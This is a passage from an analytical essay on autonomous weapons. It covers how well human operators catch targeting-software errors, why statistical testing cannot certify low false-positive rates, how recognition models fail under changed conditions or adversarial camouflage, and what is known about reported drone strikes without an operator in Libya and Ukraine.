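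None of these experiments reproduces a night shift after months without a fault. Earlier research that Kahn and colleagues cite suggests that supervisors would miss more errors in those conditions, because people missed significantly more when a machine was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied. Suppose a system makes 10 mistakes in 100 recommendations and its supervisor catches eight, so two get through. Engineers then improve the system until it makes one mistake in 100, and the supervisor, who now rarely sees one, catches only 20 per cent. On average 0.8 mistakes per 100 now get through, so overall safety has improved, but the supervisor removes only 0.2 per 100 instead of eight. An army might well conclude from these figures that it could do without the supervisor, but it would then have nobody to stop the weapon when it met conditions in which it failed every time.

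### How much of the outcome the operator determines

*The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation* (Douer and Meyer, 2018) proposes using entropy, which measures uncertainty in bits, to quantify how much a person in the loop affects what happens. A fair coin toss has an entropy of one bit, and a guaranteed result has an entropy of zero.

Let Z be what the system finally does, such as attack or hold fire, and let Y be everything the machine measured, concluded and recommended. H(Z) is the uncertainty about the outcome before anyone knows Y, and H(Z|Y) is the uncertainty that remains once they do. The person's share is the ratio of the two:

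human share = H(Z|Y) / H(Z)

The share is zero when the machine's output determines the outcome, because no uncertainty remains, and one when knowing the output doesn't help predict the outcome.

Take a machine that recommends attacking half of the objects it examines, with an operator who overrules 5 per cent of its recommendations in either direction. Before the recommendation appears, an attack is as uncertain as a coin toss, so H(Z) is one bit. Afterwards the remaining uncertainty is

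−0.05 × log₂(0.05) − 0.95 × log₂(0.95) ≈ 0.29 bits

and the operator's share is about 29 per cent. If the operator overrules only 1 per cent of recommendations, it falls to about 8 per cent. An operator who approves everything has a share of zero, despite having pressed the button for every attack.

Douer and Meyer find that the human share of responsibility is often low, even in systems that leave major functions to people. They conclude that a general policy of keeping a human in the loop is misleading because it gives designers no guidance on how to involve that person.

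The measure can expose an approval step that cannot change anything, but it is a poor guide to how good a supervisor is. An operator who ignored the machine and tossed a coin would score 100 per cent. One who correctly overruled it once in 1,000 times would score about 1 per cent, even if doing so prevented a massacre. The model assumes that the system's behaviour is stable and that analysts know the characteristics of both the machine and the person. It also leaves out time, a serious omission in a case like the Tornado's, where waiting would probably have corrected the error.

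### Why missed errors cluster

In the earlier example of a faulty weapon with 12 munitions, an operator who caught 80 per cent of errors let through an average of 0.25 wrong attacks if the misses were independent of each other, and 2.4 if the operator was either alert or passive for the whole mission.

Real operators probably fall somewhere between these extremes. Let r be the probability that an operator who has just missed an error will miss the next one as well. The expected number of wrong attacks is then

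0.2 × (1 + r + r² + … + r¹¹)

| Chance of missing the next error after missing one (r) | Expected wrong attacks | Chance that all 12 go ahead |
|---|---|---|
| 20% (independent errors) | 0.25 | About 4 in a billion |
| 50% | 0.40 | 0.01% |
| 80% | 0.93 | 1.7% |
| 90% | 1.4 | 6.3% |
| 100% (alert or passive for the whole mission) | 2.4 | 20% |

In every row the operator catches the first error 80 per cent of the time. An experiment that showed each participant a single wrong target would therefore give the same result for every row, although the worst outcome is about 50 million times as likely in the last row as in the first. To distinguish between the rows, researchers would have to show each participant several consecutive errors and record what happened after the first miss.

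There are good reasons to expect r to be high. A misleading display or a wrong belief about the weapon's mode usually persists from one target to the next, and a tired operator will still be tired a minute later. People also don't necessarily become more careful after making a mistake. Gupta reports that people in the Wharton experiment became more confident in their answers even after the assistant had misled them.

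A second supervisor helps only if they catch errors the first one misses. If each independently misses one error in five, both miss an error one time in 25. If both rely on the same false track, both may miss the error one time in five, the same rate as one supervisor alone. The operators who took the F/A-18 for a missile sat in three different places, but their judgements were still not independent.

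### When people err without a machine

People make mistakes even when no software has misled them, so a supervisor's record should be compared with that of people working unaided. Ramos, the former Ranger who authorised his men to fire on the wrong location in Afghanistan in 2009, had aircraft overhead, working radios and snipers with high-power scopes.

The commander's sources all agreed, but agreement is strong evidence only if the sources could have been wrong independently. After radio intercepts warned of an approaching enemy, his soldiers may have been quicker to see an enemy in any movement. People can therefore share an error, much as operators watching the same screen can.

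Ramos still wants a person to make the decision. In his view, software compares what its sensors detect with patterns it has learned and produces probabilities, while a soldier looking at a figure in a second-floor window uses behaviour, context and social cues to try to work out what the person intends. He does not think more data or computing power will remove this difference in close combat, where the enemy hides among civilians and tries to deceive. He also told his commander immediately that he had made the decision and was responsible for it.

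Human judgement failed in his own case, so the case is not evidence that it works under such conditions. It does support combining human judgement with software, because he thinks software comparing the sensor feeds might have flagged a contradiction. The software would then be checking the person and, like a supervisor checking a weapon, would be useful to the extent that the two make mistakes on different occasions.

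### What a supervisor needs

Commanders can't easily predict how alert an operator will be on a given night, but before they activate a weapon they can check much of what makes supervision possible. In this respect, supervising a weapon depends on preparation almost as much as delegating to it does.

A supervisor needs enough time to examine the evidence as well as to press a button. Critics at a hearing in Washington in September 2026 warned that AI may choose targets faster than people can verify them (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). Making the weapon wait solves this problem for a drone searching for lorries, but often not for a missile defence system. Hawley accepts that a mass missile attack would overwhelm operators who tried to approve each shot, so commanders should not count on those operators to catch individual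 errors.

Independent information matters as much. The Tornado's attackers would have benefited from a link to headquarters, where someone might have known that friendly aircraft were returning. A picture from a second kind of sensor would serve the same purpose for a drone. Explanations of the software's reasoning helped in the Israeli experiments, but they are less useful than independent information because an explanation based on a false radar track will still describe a missile. Operators could also record their own judgement before the machine's label appears, as participants did in the nine-country study. This takes time, so it suits slow attacks better than fast ones.

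Hawley wants training built around difficult cases, so that trainees learn from experience when to trust the system and when to check it more closely. After 2003 the Army added incidents like the two shootdowns to its courses and taught operators to question the Patriot's identifications. But it did not lengthen the training much, and its personnel system still moved people on before they became truly proficient. Similar errors came up in later trials of the software, particularly when events departed from the script. Even excellent training has limits. *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, a study from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, found that the design of cockpit systems contributes to automation bias even among highly trained airline pilots.

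The number of weapons per operator is the easiest condition to calculate. If each drone proposes a target every 10 minutes and a proper check takes 30 seconds, an operator with five drones is busy a quarter of the time. With 20 drones, the checks take all of the operator's time, and whenever two proposals arrive together the operator has to hurry or let a target go. The Cipher Brief's *Human vs. Machine*, an opinion article about Ukraine, argues that when there are more targets than any operator can review, safeguards there can exist in name only. It reports that Ukrainian front-line units are at 50 to 60 per cent of their authorised strength, which makes it difficult to insist on one operator for every few drones. Giving an operator almost nothing to do is also risky, because boredom was part of the Patriot crews' problem.

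Finally, the operator needs a control that stops the weapon and has to know what state the weapon is in. The tactical director in the F/A-18 case did not have the firing mode clearly in mind and had no order for "prepare but do not fire". Scharre says that crews of today's supervised weapons usually sit on the same ship or base as the weapon. They control it through a cable and can disable it by hand if the software stops responding. An operator supervising a distant drone has only a radio link and software, and an enemy may attack both. If the drone is programmed to carry on when the link fails, the operator may not know whether it is still attacking.

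## Whether testing can replace supervision

Delegation within limits requires an error rate measured under conditions like those of the attack. In the earlier exposure calculation, a false positive rate of 1 per cent gave a 63 per cent chance of at least one wrong attack among 100 civilian vehicles. Reducing that chance to about 1 per cent would require a false positive rate of 1 in 10,000. Testers need tens of thousands of trials to establish a rate that low, and the result holds only for the conditions the trials reproduced.

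### Why nobody can test everything

Engineers can step through the few speeds and courses that trigger a Phalanx, but a camera image can vary in far more ways. Even a small picture of 64 by 64 pixels, with 256 shades of grey, can take about 10^9,864 different forms. Most would look like static, but there are still far too many realistic ones to list. *Beyond Benchmarks* (Alblas, Liezenga and colleagues, 2026), a study from the Dutch research organisation TNO, concludes that testing every possible input is not feasible. Testers have to judge image-recognition software by how it behaves on a limited sample.

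Testers can't avoid this problem by listing conditions instead of images. Suppose only ten things about a mission matter, such as the season, the light and the altitude, and each can take five values. That makes about 9.8 million combinations, and a team that tested 1,000 a day would need almost 27 years. The F-22s whose computers failed at the date line had encountered a single condition that testing had missed.

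### How many clean trials it takes

Sampling can still set an upper limit on the failure rate. Let p be the share of civilian vehicles that a weapon wrongly attacks, and assume that each encounter is independent of the others. The chance that the weapon gets through n encounters without a mistake is (1 − p)ⁿ. Testers want n to be so large that a clean run would be unlikely if p were too high. If "unlikely" means 5 per cent, they need

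(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

For small p this gives n ≈ 3/p, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Conversely, n trials without a failure give 95 per cent confidence that the failure rate is below about 3/n. A single failure raises the number of trials needed by more than half.

| Failure rate to rule out | Trials needed with no failures | Trials needed with one failure |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 300 | 470 |
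| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 4,700 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 47,000 |

Weapons that meet the required error rate will often fail such a test. One that errs once in 20,000 encounters has half the error rate allowed in the last row, but only a 22 per cent chance of completing 30,000 trials without a mistake. It would need a true error rate of 1 in 100,000 to have about a three-in-four chance.

A trial here means an encounter with something the weapon should leave alone. A test flight past 20 civilian vehicles provides at most 20 trials, so 30,000 trials would take at least 1,500 flights. Repeated pictures of the same van in the same light add very little. *Comparative Study of Out-of-the-Box Technology for Automatic Target Detection and Recognition* (Liezenga, Nijskens and colleagues, 2026) used a military test set of 3,316 video frames from only 80 videos, which the project's partners shot at one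 site in France and one in Norway. If a weapon made no mistakes on such a set, counting each frame as a trial would put its failure rate below about 1 in 1,100, while counting each video as a trial would put it only below 1 in 27. Even the second limit is generous, because 67 of the videos came from the Norwegian site.

Simulation can supply many trials cheaply, but the results may not carry over to real conditions. *Combining SAR Simulators to Train ATR Models with Synthetic Data* (2025) explains that recognition software trained on simulated radar images does not generalise well to real ones. Rainey, Hausmann and colleagues (2025), in *Latent space analysis and generalization to out-of-distribution data*, measured this gap for the US Navy and Air Force. They trained 50 copies of a classifier on simulated radar images of ten types of vehicle. On average, the copies correctly identified 94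 per cent of new simulated images but only 79 per cent of real ones, even though the researchers had tuned the training to improve performance on real images. Success in a simulator is therefore evidence about the weapon only to the extent that somebody has checked the simulator against reality.

### Changed terrain, sensors and weather

The 3/n limit applies only if the trials are representative of future encounters. Jules Hurst, in an essay collected by the Modern War Institute at West Point, imagines a naval mine that uses an algorithm to tell warships from civilian vessels. Many navies would want its error rate to be extremely low, but Hurst doubts that anyone could predict the rate for all circumstances, even after extensive testing.

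*ATRNet-STAR* (2025) shows how much a change in conditions can affect software that identifies vehicles. Drones took radar pictures of 40 types of civilian vehicle in a city, at a factory, in woodland and on open ground. The researchers trained software to tell the types apart, then changed one condition at a time between training and testing. The table gives the results for the model that did best when conditions stayed the same.

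| What changed between training and testing | Vehicles identified correctly |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 96.4% |
| Radar frequency band | 89.2% |
| Radar polarisation | 84.6% |
| Angle looking down, from 15° to 30° | 58.1% |
| Side from which the radar saw the vehicle | 26.4% |
| Angle looking down, from 15° to 60° | 20.5% |
| Terrain, from open ground to city, factory and woodland | 19.5% |

In woodland alone, the model scored 2.7 per cent, about the same as picking one of the 40 types at random. On new terrain, the best of the ten models scored 33.6 per cent. A shortage of training pictures explains only part of the drop. In another test under similar conditions, the model in the table scored 85.2 per cent on 50 types after training on slightly fewer pictures.

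Telling two makes of car apart is harder than telling a tank from a bus, so these figures are not false positive rates for a weapon. They are more useful for comparing the effects of different kinds of change. A new radar band lowered the model's score by 7 percentage points, and new terrain lowered it by 77. A commander could not have guessed that difference from the score of 96.4 per cent. *SARATR-X-v2* (2026), which describes the model's successor, acknowledges that its evidence does not yet establish robustness across sensors and resolutions.

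Accuracy can vary just as much on footage from a real war. Alblas and colleagues tested a general-purpose classifier on 289 pictures of vehicles from three videos of the fighting in Ukraine. It classified 81 per cent correctly on the first video, 45 per cent on the second and 88 per cent on the third, depending on the quality of the footage. The average of the three scores, 71 per cent, would have been a poor prediction of its accuracy on any of the videos.

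Liezenga and colleagues gave their software an easier task. It had only to find people and vehicles, and did not have to tell a tank from a family car. The best off-the-shelf model approached 30 per cent average precision, a score that reflects both how many objects the software finds and how many of its detections are right. None of the models had been trained on the military footage, and the researchers conclude that such training is still crucial. Their result is a reason not to put civilian software straight into a weapon, but it does not show how well purpose-built software would perform.

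A different camera can have a similar effect. *What Limits Thermal Infrared Drone Detection?* (2026) tested software that finds drones in heat images, as a counter-drone gun might have to do. On three datasets, models scored between 0.69 and 0.75 out of 1 when trained on images from the same dataset. Models trained on greyscale images scored below 0.095 on another dataset that used false colour, while a model trained on that dataset scored 0.418. The researchers could not isolate the cause because the scenery and camera positions also differed. They also found that a camera's automatic contrast adjustment could make the software suddenly lose a drone.

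The effect of weather is harder to measure. *Beyond Clear Skies* (2026) finds that existing image collections for drone detection often include too little bad weather and seasonal change, so a good score on them is weak evidence that a detector will work in a snowstorm.

More testing in one place can make a weapon worse elsewhere. Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues (2025), in *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications*, describe a weapon that engineers train on many landscapes but test only in temperate parts of Europe. Each fix for a problem found in testing may fit the software more closely to the test site and harm its performance in the tropics. Conditions also change during a war. *Technical Risks of (Lethal) Autonomous Weapons Systems* gives the example of new uniforms, which can make unchanged software less accurate at recognising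 combatants.

Testers also cannot assume that two versions built in the same way will fail in the same places. The 50 copies that Rainey and colleagues trained differed only in the random numbers from which training began. Their accuracy on real pictures ranged from 70 to 87 per cent at familiar angles and from 11 to 96 per cent at a much steeper angle. The steeper-angle test used only 114 pictures of two types of vehicle, so the exact figures are uncertain, but the spread is far too wide for an army to test one copy and rely on the results for another.

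### Enemies who look for the flaw

The statistics are also valid only if encounters arrive roughly at random, but an enemy can choose what to show the weapon. Suppose a weapon misreads one scene in 10,000. If the enemy learns to reproduce such a scene, the weapon may fail every time.

*Towards Universal Physical Adversarial Attacks* (2026) tested specially designed camouflage on a scale model of a vehicle, at various distances and angles. The camouflage defeated recognition software in about seven out of ten trials. It worked less well than in simulation, and battlefield conditions are very different from a test on a scale model. In the simulator, a pattern designed for one car also worked on a sports car and a minibus, so an enemy might not need a new pattern for each vehicle.

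Camouflage that hides a tank causes a missed strike, but a decoy that makes the weapon detect a target where there is none is more dangerous to civilians. An army could transmit a false radar signal near a civilian building to waste its enemy's munitions or to have its enemy blamed for the deaths, and a Harpy that dived on the signal would be working as designed.

The US Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Directive 3000.09, 2023) requires realistic tests against opponents who adapt and take countermeasures. Such tests are worth running because a team of specialists may find a trick before the enemy does. But if the team finds nothing in 1,000 hours, no equivalent of the 3/n rule can turn that into a failure rate, because the result depends on how inventive the team was. The enemy will also have longer to look.

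### Weapons that keep learning

When a weapon keeps learning after activation, which is one of the ICRC's grounds for a ban, this also invalidates its certification, because the version of the software that attacks was never tested. Ayeza Areej makes this argument in Homeland Security Newswire's *When Weapons Can Learn, Humans Need to Stay in Control* and adds that an enemy could use camouflage or electronic deception to distort the data the weapon learns from.

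Areej offers no measurements, but Liezenga and colleagues show that further training can improve performance on one task and harm it on another. After they retrained their detectors on drone footage of Chinese towns and suburbs, the detectors got better at finding objects from the air and worse at finding them from the ground. The researchers noticed because they tested both views. A weapon that learned during a mission could change in the same way without anyone testing it.

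Testers could try to certify the weapon's learning process instead of any one version it produces. They would then have to sample the sequences of data the weapon might learn from, as well as the objects it might meet afterwards. This makes the problem much larger, and an enemy could influence both the data and the objects.

### Swarms and opposing machines

Knowing how one drone behaves is not enough to predict how a group will behave. Suppose 20 drones examine the same civilian lorry, and each has an independent 1 per cent chance of mistaking it for a target. If the swarm attacks whenever any drone reports a target, the chance of a wrong attack is 18 per cent. If it attacks only when at least two drones report one, the chance falls to 1.7 per cent. If all 20 run the same software and make the same mistakes at the same time, the chance is 1 per cent under either rule. Testers who knew only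 one drone's error rate could not tell which of these figures applied.

Real swarms are even harder to test because the drones also react to one another's movements and messages. If each of 50 drones could be in just five states, the swarm could be in about 10^35 states. Testers can sample the swarm's behavior by flying it, but one flight of 50 drones is closer to one trial than to 50.

An army is even less able to test its weapons against the enemy's, because the enemy keeps its software secret. Simmons-Edler and colleagues imagine an autonomous weapon on a border patrol that mistakes warning shots for an attack and returns fire. If the warning shots came from another machine, that machine might respond in turn. Each side could have tested its own weapon thoroughly and still not know how the two would behave together.

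The best-documented case of this kind comes from finance. On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, American share prices plunged within minutes and then recovered most of the loss. Federal regulators reported later that year that an investment firm had used a program to sell 75,000 share-index futures contracts, worth about $4.1 billion. The program set its pace by trading volume, regardless of price. High-speed trading programs bought the contracts and began selling them to one another, which raised the volume, so the first program sold faster. In one 14-second period, the high-speed firms traded more than 27,000 contracts but increased their combined holdings by only about 200. Economists have since disputed how much the first program contributed, and prosecutors later accused a British trader of adding to the pressure with fake orders.

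The crash arose from the way the programs responded to each other, and none of the main ones had to malfunction. Their owners could have tested each one separately without foreseeing it. Deliberate deception may have made the crash worse, and it could do the same in a war.

An automatic safeguard stopped the fall by pausing trading in the futures for five seconds. This somewhat supports delegation, because the exchange had set the limit in advance and no supervisor had to notice the problem. But the exchange could halt every trader at once, and exchanges later cancelled thousands of the most absurd trades, whereas nobody has the power to pause two opposing armies or undo the deaths from a strike.

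### What technical safeguards can guarantee

Engineers can respond to these problems in several ways, most effectively by restricting where and how the weapon operates, which lowers the standard it has to meet. If a smaller search area means it encounters 10 civilian vehicles instead of 100, a false positive rate of 1 in 1,000 is enough to keep the chance of a wrong attack near 1 per cent. Testers then need 3,000 trials without a false positive instead of 30,000, and can more easily make those trials resemble the mission.

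A working timer can ensure that the weapon stops on time, and a boundary can keep it in the right area as long as its navigation works. But the ground inside the boundary may still differ from the test range. Testing therefore comes closest to replacing supervision when both the target profile and the surroundings are simple, as with a ship's defensive guns on the open sea. Even then, Directive 3000.09 exempts the guns from its senior review only if an operator supervises them.

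Another reply is to add a monitor that detects unfamiliar inputs and aborts the attack. Rainey and colleagues tested a common type, which flags a new picture if the network's internal representation of it is too far from that of every training picture. They set it to flag about 1 per cent of familiar pictures.

The copy of the classifier that had done best in an earlier check got 172 of 1,345 real pictures wrong. A weapon that aborted whenever the monitor raised an alarm would have avoided 96 of those mistakes and made the other 76, but it would also have discarded 336 correct identifications. Of the pictures taken from the steep angle, the monitor flagged 96 per cent for this copy, which identified 81 per cent of them correctly, and 88 per cent for another copy, which identified only 26 per cent correctly. Rainey and colleagues conclude that the method is not a good proxy for whether the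 classifier can do its job. They tested one type of monitor in detail on a narrow set of radar pictures, so better monitors may exist.

A monitor of this kind can guarantee a low rate of false alarms on familiar inputs, but not that it will catch mistakes, because software can get familiar inputs wrong and unfamiliar ones right. Aborting also has to be safe. A drone searching for lorries can fly home, but a missile-defence system that aborts may let the missile through.

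Freezing a weapon's software stops it from learning after deployment. This guarantees that the army fields the version it tested, provided that it copies that version exactly and does not train a new one. Freezing does not address changes in the terrain, the enemy's uniforms or the weather. It also lets the enemy study a weapon that stays the same, so an army at war will want to update its weapons often.

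Updates can improve the software. In *Adapting Vehicle Detectors for Aerial Imagery to Unseen Domains with Weak Supervision*, Fang, Jeon and colleagues (2025) adapted software that finds vehicles in aerial pictures to places it had not trained on, which improved performance by 4 to 23 per cent compared with training on the original places alone. But an update that helps in one setting may do harm in another, as the Chinese drone footage did, so testers have to repeat the old tests as well as run new ones. If the army needs 30,000 clean trials for each version and updates the software every week, testing will not keep up with the updates.

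Directive 3000.09 therefore requires a new senior review only when the software, mission, surroundings, targets or expected countermeasures differ substantially from what officials approved. Officials must also monitor whether smaller changes call for more testing. A Pentagon memorandum on counter-drone systems from autumn 2026, reproduced in The St. Kitts Nevis Observer's *Department of War Accelerates Counter-UAS Employment to Defend American Airspace Sovereignty*, similarly bars the armed services from repeating a safety review for the same system and use unless a material change creates a new risk. This rule is sensible for a new bracket or cable, but finding out whether a change to a neural network created a new risk may take a full set of tests.

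Retesting also needs staff. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* reports that a Senate bill would make the Pentagon's operational testing office responsible for ensuring that autonomous weapons work as expected in realistic conditions. The Pentagon's budget request would cut that office's funding by two thirds.

Fielding the weapons in stages addresses the shortage of realistic trials. An army could first send out a few weapons that cannot fire but record what they would have attacked, then let them attack with an operator's approval, and remove the operator only after a long record without errors. If 100 drones each flew 15 missions and passed 20 civilian vehicles on each, they would provide 30,000 encounters under real conditions, although many would not be independent. The early stages also limit how many weapons an undiscovered flaw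 can affect.

Somebody would have to find out what each recorded object really was, which is difficult behind enemy lines. The record would also lose some of its value once the enemy saw the weapon in action and began to adapt. Still, this is probably the strongest of the engineers' replies, because it tests the weapon in the war where the army will use it. The army would have to supervise the weapon while collecting the evidence that could justify ending supervision, so this approach can't help an army that wants to start with full delegation.

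### Whether explanations help a commander

Some researchers hope to make software more predictable by having it explain its outputs. For image software, the explanation is often a heatmap of the parts of a picture that most influenced the result. Wood (2024), in *Explainable AI in the military domain*, argues that such explanations mainly help the engineers who design a weapon or investigate its failures. They don't help during an attack under full delegation, because nobody is there to read them. Before launch, nobody knows exactly what the weapon will encounter, so a list of everything that might influence it would be too long to use or incomplete.

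Explanations can also mislead. Wood cites software that produced two heatmaps for the same photograph of a dog, one showing the evidence that the animal was a Siberian husky and the other showing the evidence that it was a flute. The two heatmaps looked almost the same. An operator who saw only the first might have taken it as proof that the software understood the picture.

Wood argues that users need to know when a weapon will and won't work, and can often learn this without knowing why. Soldiers already use weapons whose engineering they can't explain. The argument is good for conditions that testers have covered, but under new conditions, knowing why the software made its past mistakes might be the only clue to what it will do next. For example, if engineers found that it recognised tanks partly by the mud around them, they could warn commanders about deserts and paved roads before anyone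 had run a trial there.

To find such patterns, somebody has to look through large numbers of heatmaps by hand. Alblas and colleagues tried to speed this up with a second AI system that groups test pictures by their surroundings and describes each group in five words, so that testers can see where the mistakes are concentrated. On photographs of dogs, the method picked out disturbances that the researchers had added to simulate problems in the field. On military pictures, the descriptions of different groups overlapped, and the researchers do not think the method is ready to replace human testers. If it improves, it could give commanders something more useful than a heatmap, such as a warning that the weapon makes most of its mistakes in snow.

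## Attacks made without contact with an operator

Armies have reportedly used weapons that picked their own targets while nobody could watch or stop them, first in Libya in 2020 and more recently in Ukraine. These attacks leave little to study, although they should be the best evidence of how such weapons behave without an operator. A drone without a data link sends back no video, and Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) points out that investigators may not find an operator log either. They have to rely on wreckage, radio monitoring and accounts from people with an interest in the findings.

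### Drones with an optional operator

The Kargu-2 is a small Turkish quadcopter that dives on its target and explodes. The UN Panel of Experts on Libya (2021), which monitored the arms embargo, described its use by the Tripoli government's forces during an offensive against Khalifa Haftar's army that began in March 2020. The panel reported that remotely piloted aircraft or autonomous weapons such as the Kargu-2 hunted down supply convoys and retreating troops, but did not specify which. It also said that users had programmed the autonomous weapons to attack "without requiring data connectivity" with an operator.

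The passage does not establish that machines had hunted people on their own for the first time, although several news outlets took it to mean that. The "or" leaves open which weapon made which attack, and a drone that can attack without a link to an operator may still have had one. The Lieber Institute's *The Kargu-2 Autonomous Attack Drone* (2021) notes that the panel does not say for certain that such systems killed anyone. The panel does mention "significant casualties", but the phrase refers to the Pantsir air-defence systems of Haftar's troops. An article in The Verge took it to refer to the troops themselves.

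*Libya, The Use of Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems*, a teaching case by Rešlová, includes that article along with the doubts of two specialists. Jack McDonald of King's College London thought that somebody could have used the Kargu-2 autonomously, but that no outsider knew whether anyone had. Howitzers and long-range missiles were firing in the same battle, which makes it even harder to tell which weapon killed whom. Zachary Kallenborn read the panel's report as strongly implying autonomous use, but pointed out that a Kargu-2 operating autonomously looks exactly like one flown by a pilot.

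The Turkish side denied the report. Özgür Güleryüz, chief executive of the manufacturer STM, said that an operator presses a button, according to the EurAsian Times. TurDef's *Demir Denies UN Report* quotes İsmail Demir, then head of Turkey's defence procurement agency, as saying that the Turkish armed forces have an unambiguous procedure for the final order. Demir was describing Turkish practice, but the panel was writing about a Libyan government's forces with Turkish advisers. The drone's abilities are also in dispute. Shephard Media's *Turkish drone maker denies autonomous strike capability* reports that STM denies the drone can strike autonomously, while Al-Monitor's *Turkish drone sets international buzz over killer robots* (2021) describes an autonomous mode that needs no link.

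The evidence on Russia's V2U, a winged loitering munition, includes wreckage. Long War Journal's *Ukrainian intelligence details Russia’s new V2U autonomous loitering munition* (2025) dates its first known combat use to February 2025, in Ukraine's Sumy region. By mid-May, Serhii Beskrestnov, a Ukrainian drone expert who works closely with the military, estimated that Russia was using up to 30 to 50 a day. Ukraine's military intelligence agency then published an inventory of the drone's parts. Hubina (2025), in *Ukrainian intelligence reveals components of new Russian AI-powered drone*, quotes the agency's conclusion that the V2U can "autonomously search for and select targets".

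The parts include a camera, an Nvidia Jetson Orin module (a small computer that can run image-recognition software) and a drive that may hold pictures of the terrain for navigation. There is also a mobile-network router with a Ukrainian SIM card, which lets a pilot fly the drone by hand. The parts are therefore good evidence of what the V2U can do, but they give little indication of whether a pilot or the software chose the target on any one flight.

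In May 2025 Beskrestnov reported that seven V2Us had attacked the village of Velykyi Burluk. They formed a circle, apparently identifying one another by the colours on their wings, then dived. He believed that they had detected vehicles near a parcel depot and people at a market, and had selected them as targets. John Hardie writes in the Long War Journal that, if the drones did choose their own targets, the software may have failed to tell civilian vehicles from military ones, or the Russians may have programmed it to attack civilian vehicles because soldiers on both sides often use them. Alternatively, a pilot may have picked the targets over the mobile network.

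These explanations have opposite implications for predictability. If a software error caused the attack, it was an unintended engagement. If the programmers had programmed the weapon to attack civilian vehicles, the outcome was predictable to them, though not to the people in the market. The attack would have looked the same to witnesses in either case.

### Drones with no link

In June 2026 Oleksandr Kokhanovskyy, founder of the Ukrainian company Aero Center, told New Scientist about a trial of ten quadcopters near Bakhmut and Chasiv Yar. The drones flew three to five kilometres towards the front in about ten minutes, then switched to what he called "Terminator mode", in which onboard AI searched for and attacked targets. The crew had no video and no way to intervene. Tom's Hardware's *Ukraine used ten AI-controlled ‘Terminator’ drones to kill Russian soldiers* (2026) quotes him saying that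 piloted drones later found "a couple of soldiers, one truck".

This is the plainest statement by anyone connected with a weapon that it killed people without an operator, but the account rests on one man, who supplied the technology and was not at the trial. Інше ТВ's *Українські дрони з ШІ "Термінатор" пройшли випробування* (2026) reports that an unnamed military unit ran the trial and that the defence ministry did not answer questions about it. The date is also uncertain. "Two years ago" suggests mid-2024, but the Ukrainian reports place the trial during a Ukrainian counteroffensive, and the large one around Bakhmut took place in 2023.

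Nobody appears to have directly contradicted Kokhanovskyy. According to Главком's *Автономні дрони без пілота вперше знищили окупантів в Україні*, he said his company's technology had not gone into wider use because the ministry forbids full autonomy in the last stage of an attack. An officer from a unit that had no part in the trial said his soldiers always keep an operator in the loop.

The result is also an inference, because the piloted drones could show bodies and a wrecked truck, but not which drone had hit them or whether artillery had. They could not show what the ten drones had observed but not attacked, which is half of the information needed to calculate a false positive rate.

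Kokhanovskyy was nevertheless sure of the outcome: "We just launch it and we know everything will be dead." His confidence came from the choice of area, not from knowledge of individual targets. This is the crudest form of the argument for delegation within limits, and it works only if everyone in the area is a lawful target, because "everything" would also have included any wounded soldiers or medics there.

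Investigators have much more to go on in Zaporizhzhia, where a Russian Molniya drone exploded beside a petrol station on 6 July 2026 and killed a 19-year-old student and two men. The New York Times reported in August that AI had guided it without an operator. Meduza's *NYT* (2026) sets out the evidence, which comes from Ukrainian officials and drone experts:

- The drones had cameras but no antennas for contact with an operator.
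- The one that killed the three people was flying in a group of about six, none of which was transmitting.
- Investigators found Jetson Orin modules in the wreckage. The one from the drone that struck Zaporizhzhia was unencrypted and held pictures of the terrain.
- Its code, the experts said, listed the kinds of object it had been trained to recognise and attack.

The code matters most in determining whether a drone chose its own target. Rzeczpospolita's *Rosja testuje nową broń AI. Są pierwsze ofiary* explains that a missing antenna does not by itself prove this, because the drone could have been following a fixed route. The module does not prove it either, since The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* reports that Ukraine found the same part in a Russian cruise missile.

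Nvidia confirmed that the module in the newspaper's photographs was its product, but outsiders have confirmed little else. The reporters saw two other drones that had failed to explode, but the article does not show the wreckage of the one that killed people. Kateryna Bondar of CSIS called the attack the first documented case of its kind, though in Rzeczpospolita's version she said this depended on the findings holding up. Meduza's article includes no Russian response.

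If the Ukrainian account is right, operators sent the drone to a particular petrol station, where the software was to pick the exact point of impact, probably a propane tank. The drone failed to steer round a neighbouring building and exploded there, and there is no sign that it mistook one object for another. If it had worked as intended, it would have struck the station's fuel tanks, possibly killing more people. The people who launched it could have foreseen civilian casualties from their choice of destination, so the case is weak evidence that removing the operator made the outcome less predictable.

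It is also a borderline case of autonomy. If the target was the station, people selected it and the software only refined the aim, but if it was the tank, the software selected it. Neither the July attack nor the ten-drone trial involved software that was still learning in battle, as an article in Homeland Security Newswire acknowledges, so neither tests the ICRC's concern about weapons that change after activation.

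### Choosing the target before the signal fails

According to Just Security, the drones used in Operation Spiderweb, the raid on Russian airfields, had software that could identify and prioritise targets. But operators had already chosen the targets, so if the signal failed, they would still have known what a drone was aimed at, although they could not have stopped the strike.

The operators may not deserve all the credit for this. Bombers parked on a military airfield are large, stationary and usually some distance from civilians, so a drone searching the same airfield alone might have found few wrong targets to hit. Just Security does not report how many drones lost their signal, and without that number nobody can tell how many of the strikes the software completed.

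### What a weapon does when the link fails

A crew may launch a drone intending to approve its attack, then lose contact before the drone finds a target. Defenders put jammers near what they most want to protect, so the link tends to fail as the drone gets close. The weapon is then under full delegation, and the enemy has in effect chosen when supervision ends.

Jamming also affects navigation. Ukraine's defence ministry says that Russian systems can block or falsify navigation signals more than 50 kilometres behind the front (Ukrainska Pravda, *Ukraine's defence ministry explains how AI-enabled drones are disrupting Russian logistics*, 2026). Ukraine therefore fits its drones with computers that help them find and engage targets and recognise decoys. *AI-driven drone used by Russia in Sumy poses new threat* (NV, 2025) reports a Ukrainian assessment that the V2U has only one satellite-navigation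 module, probably because Russia expects Ukraine to jam it.

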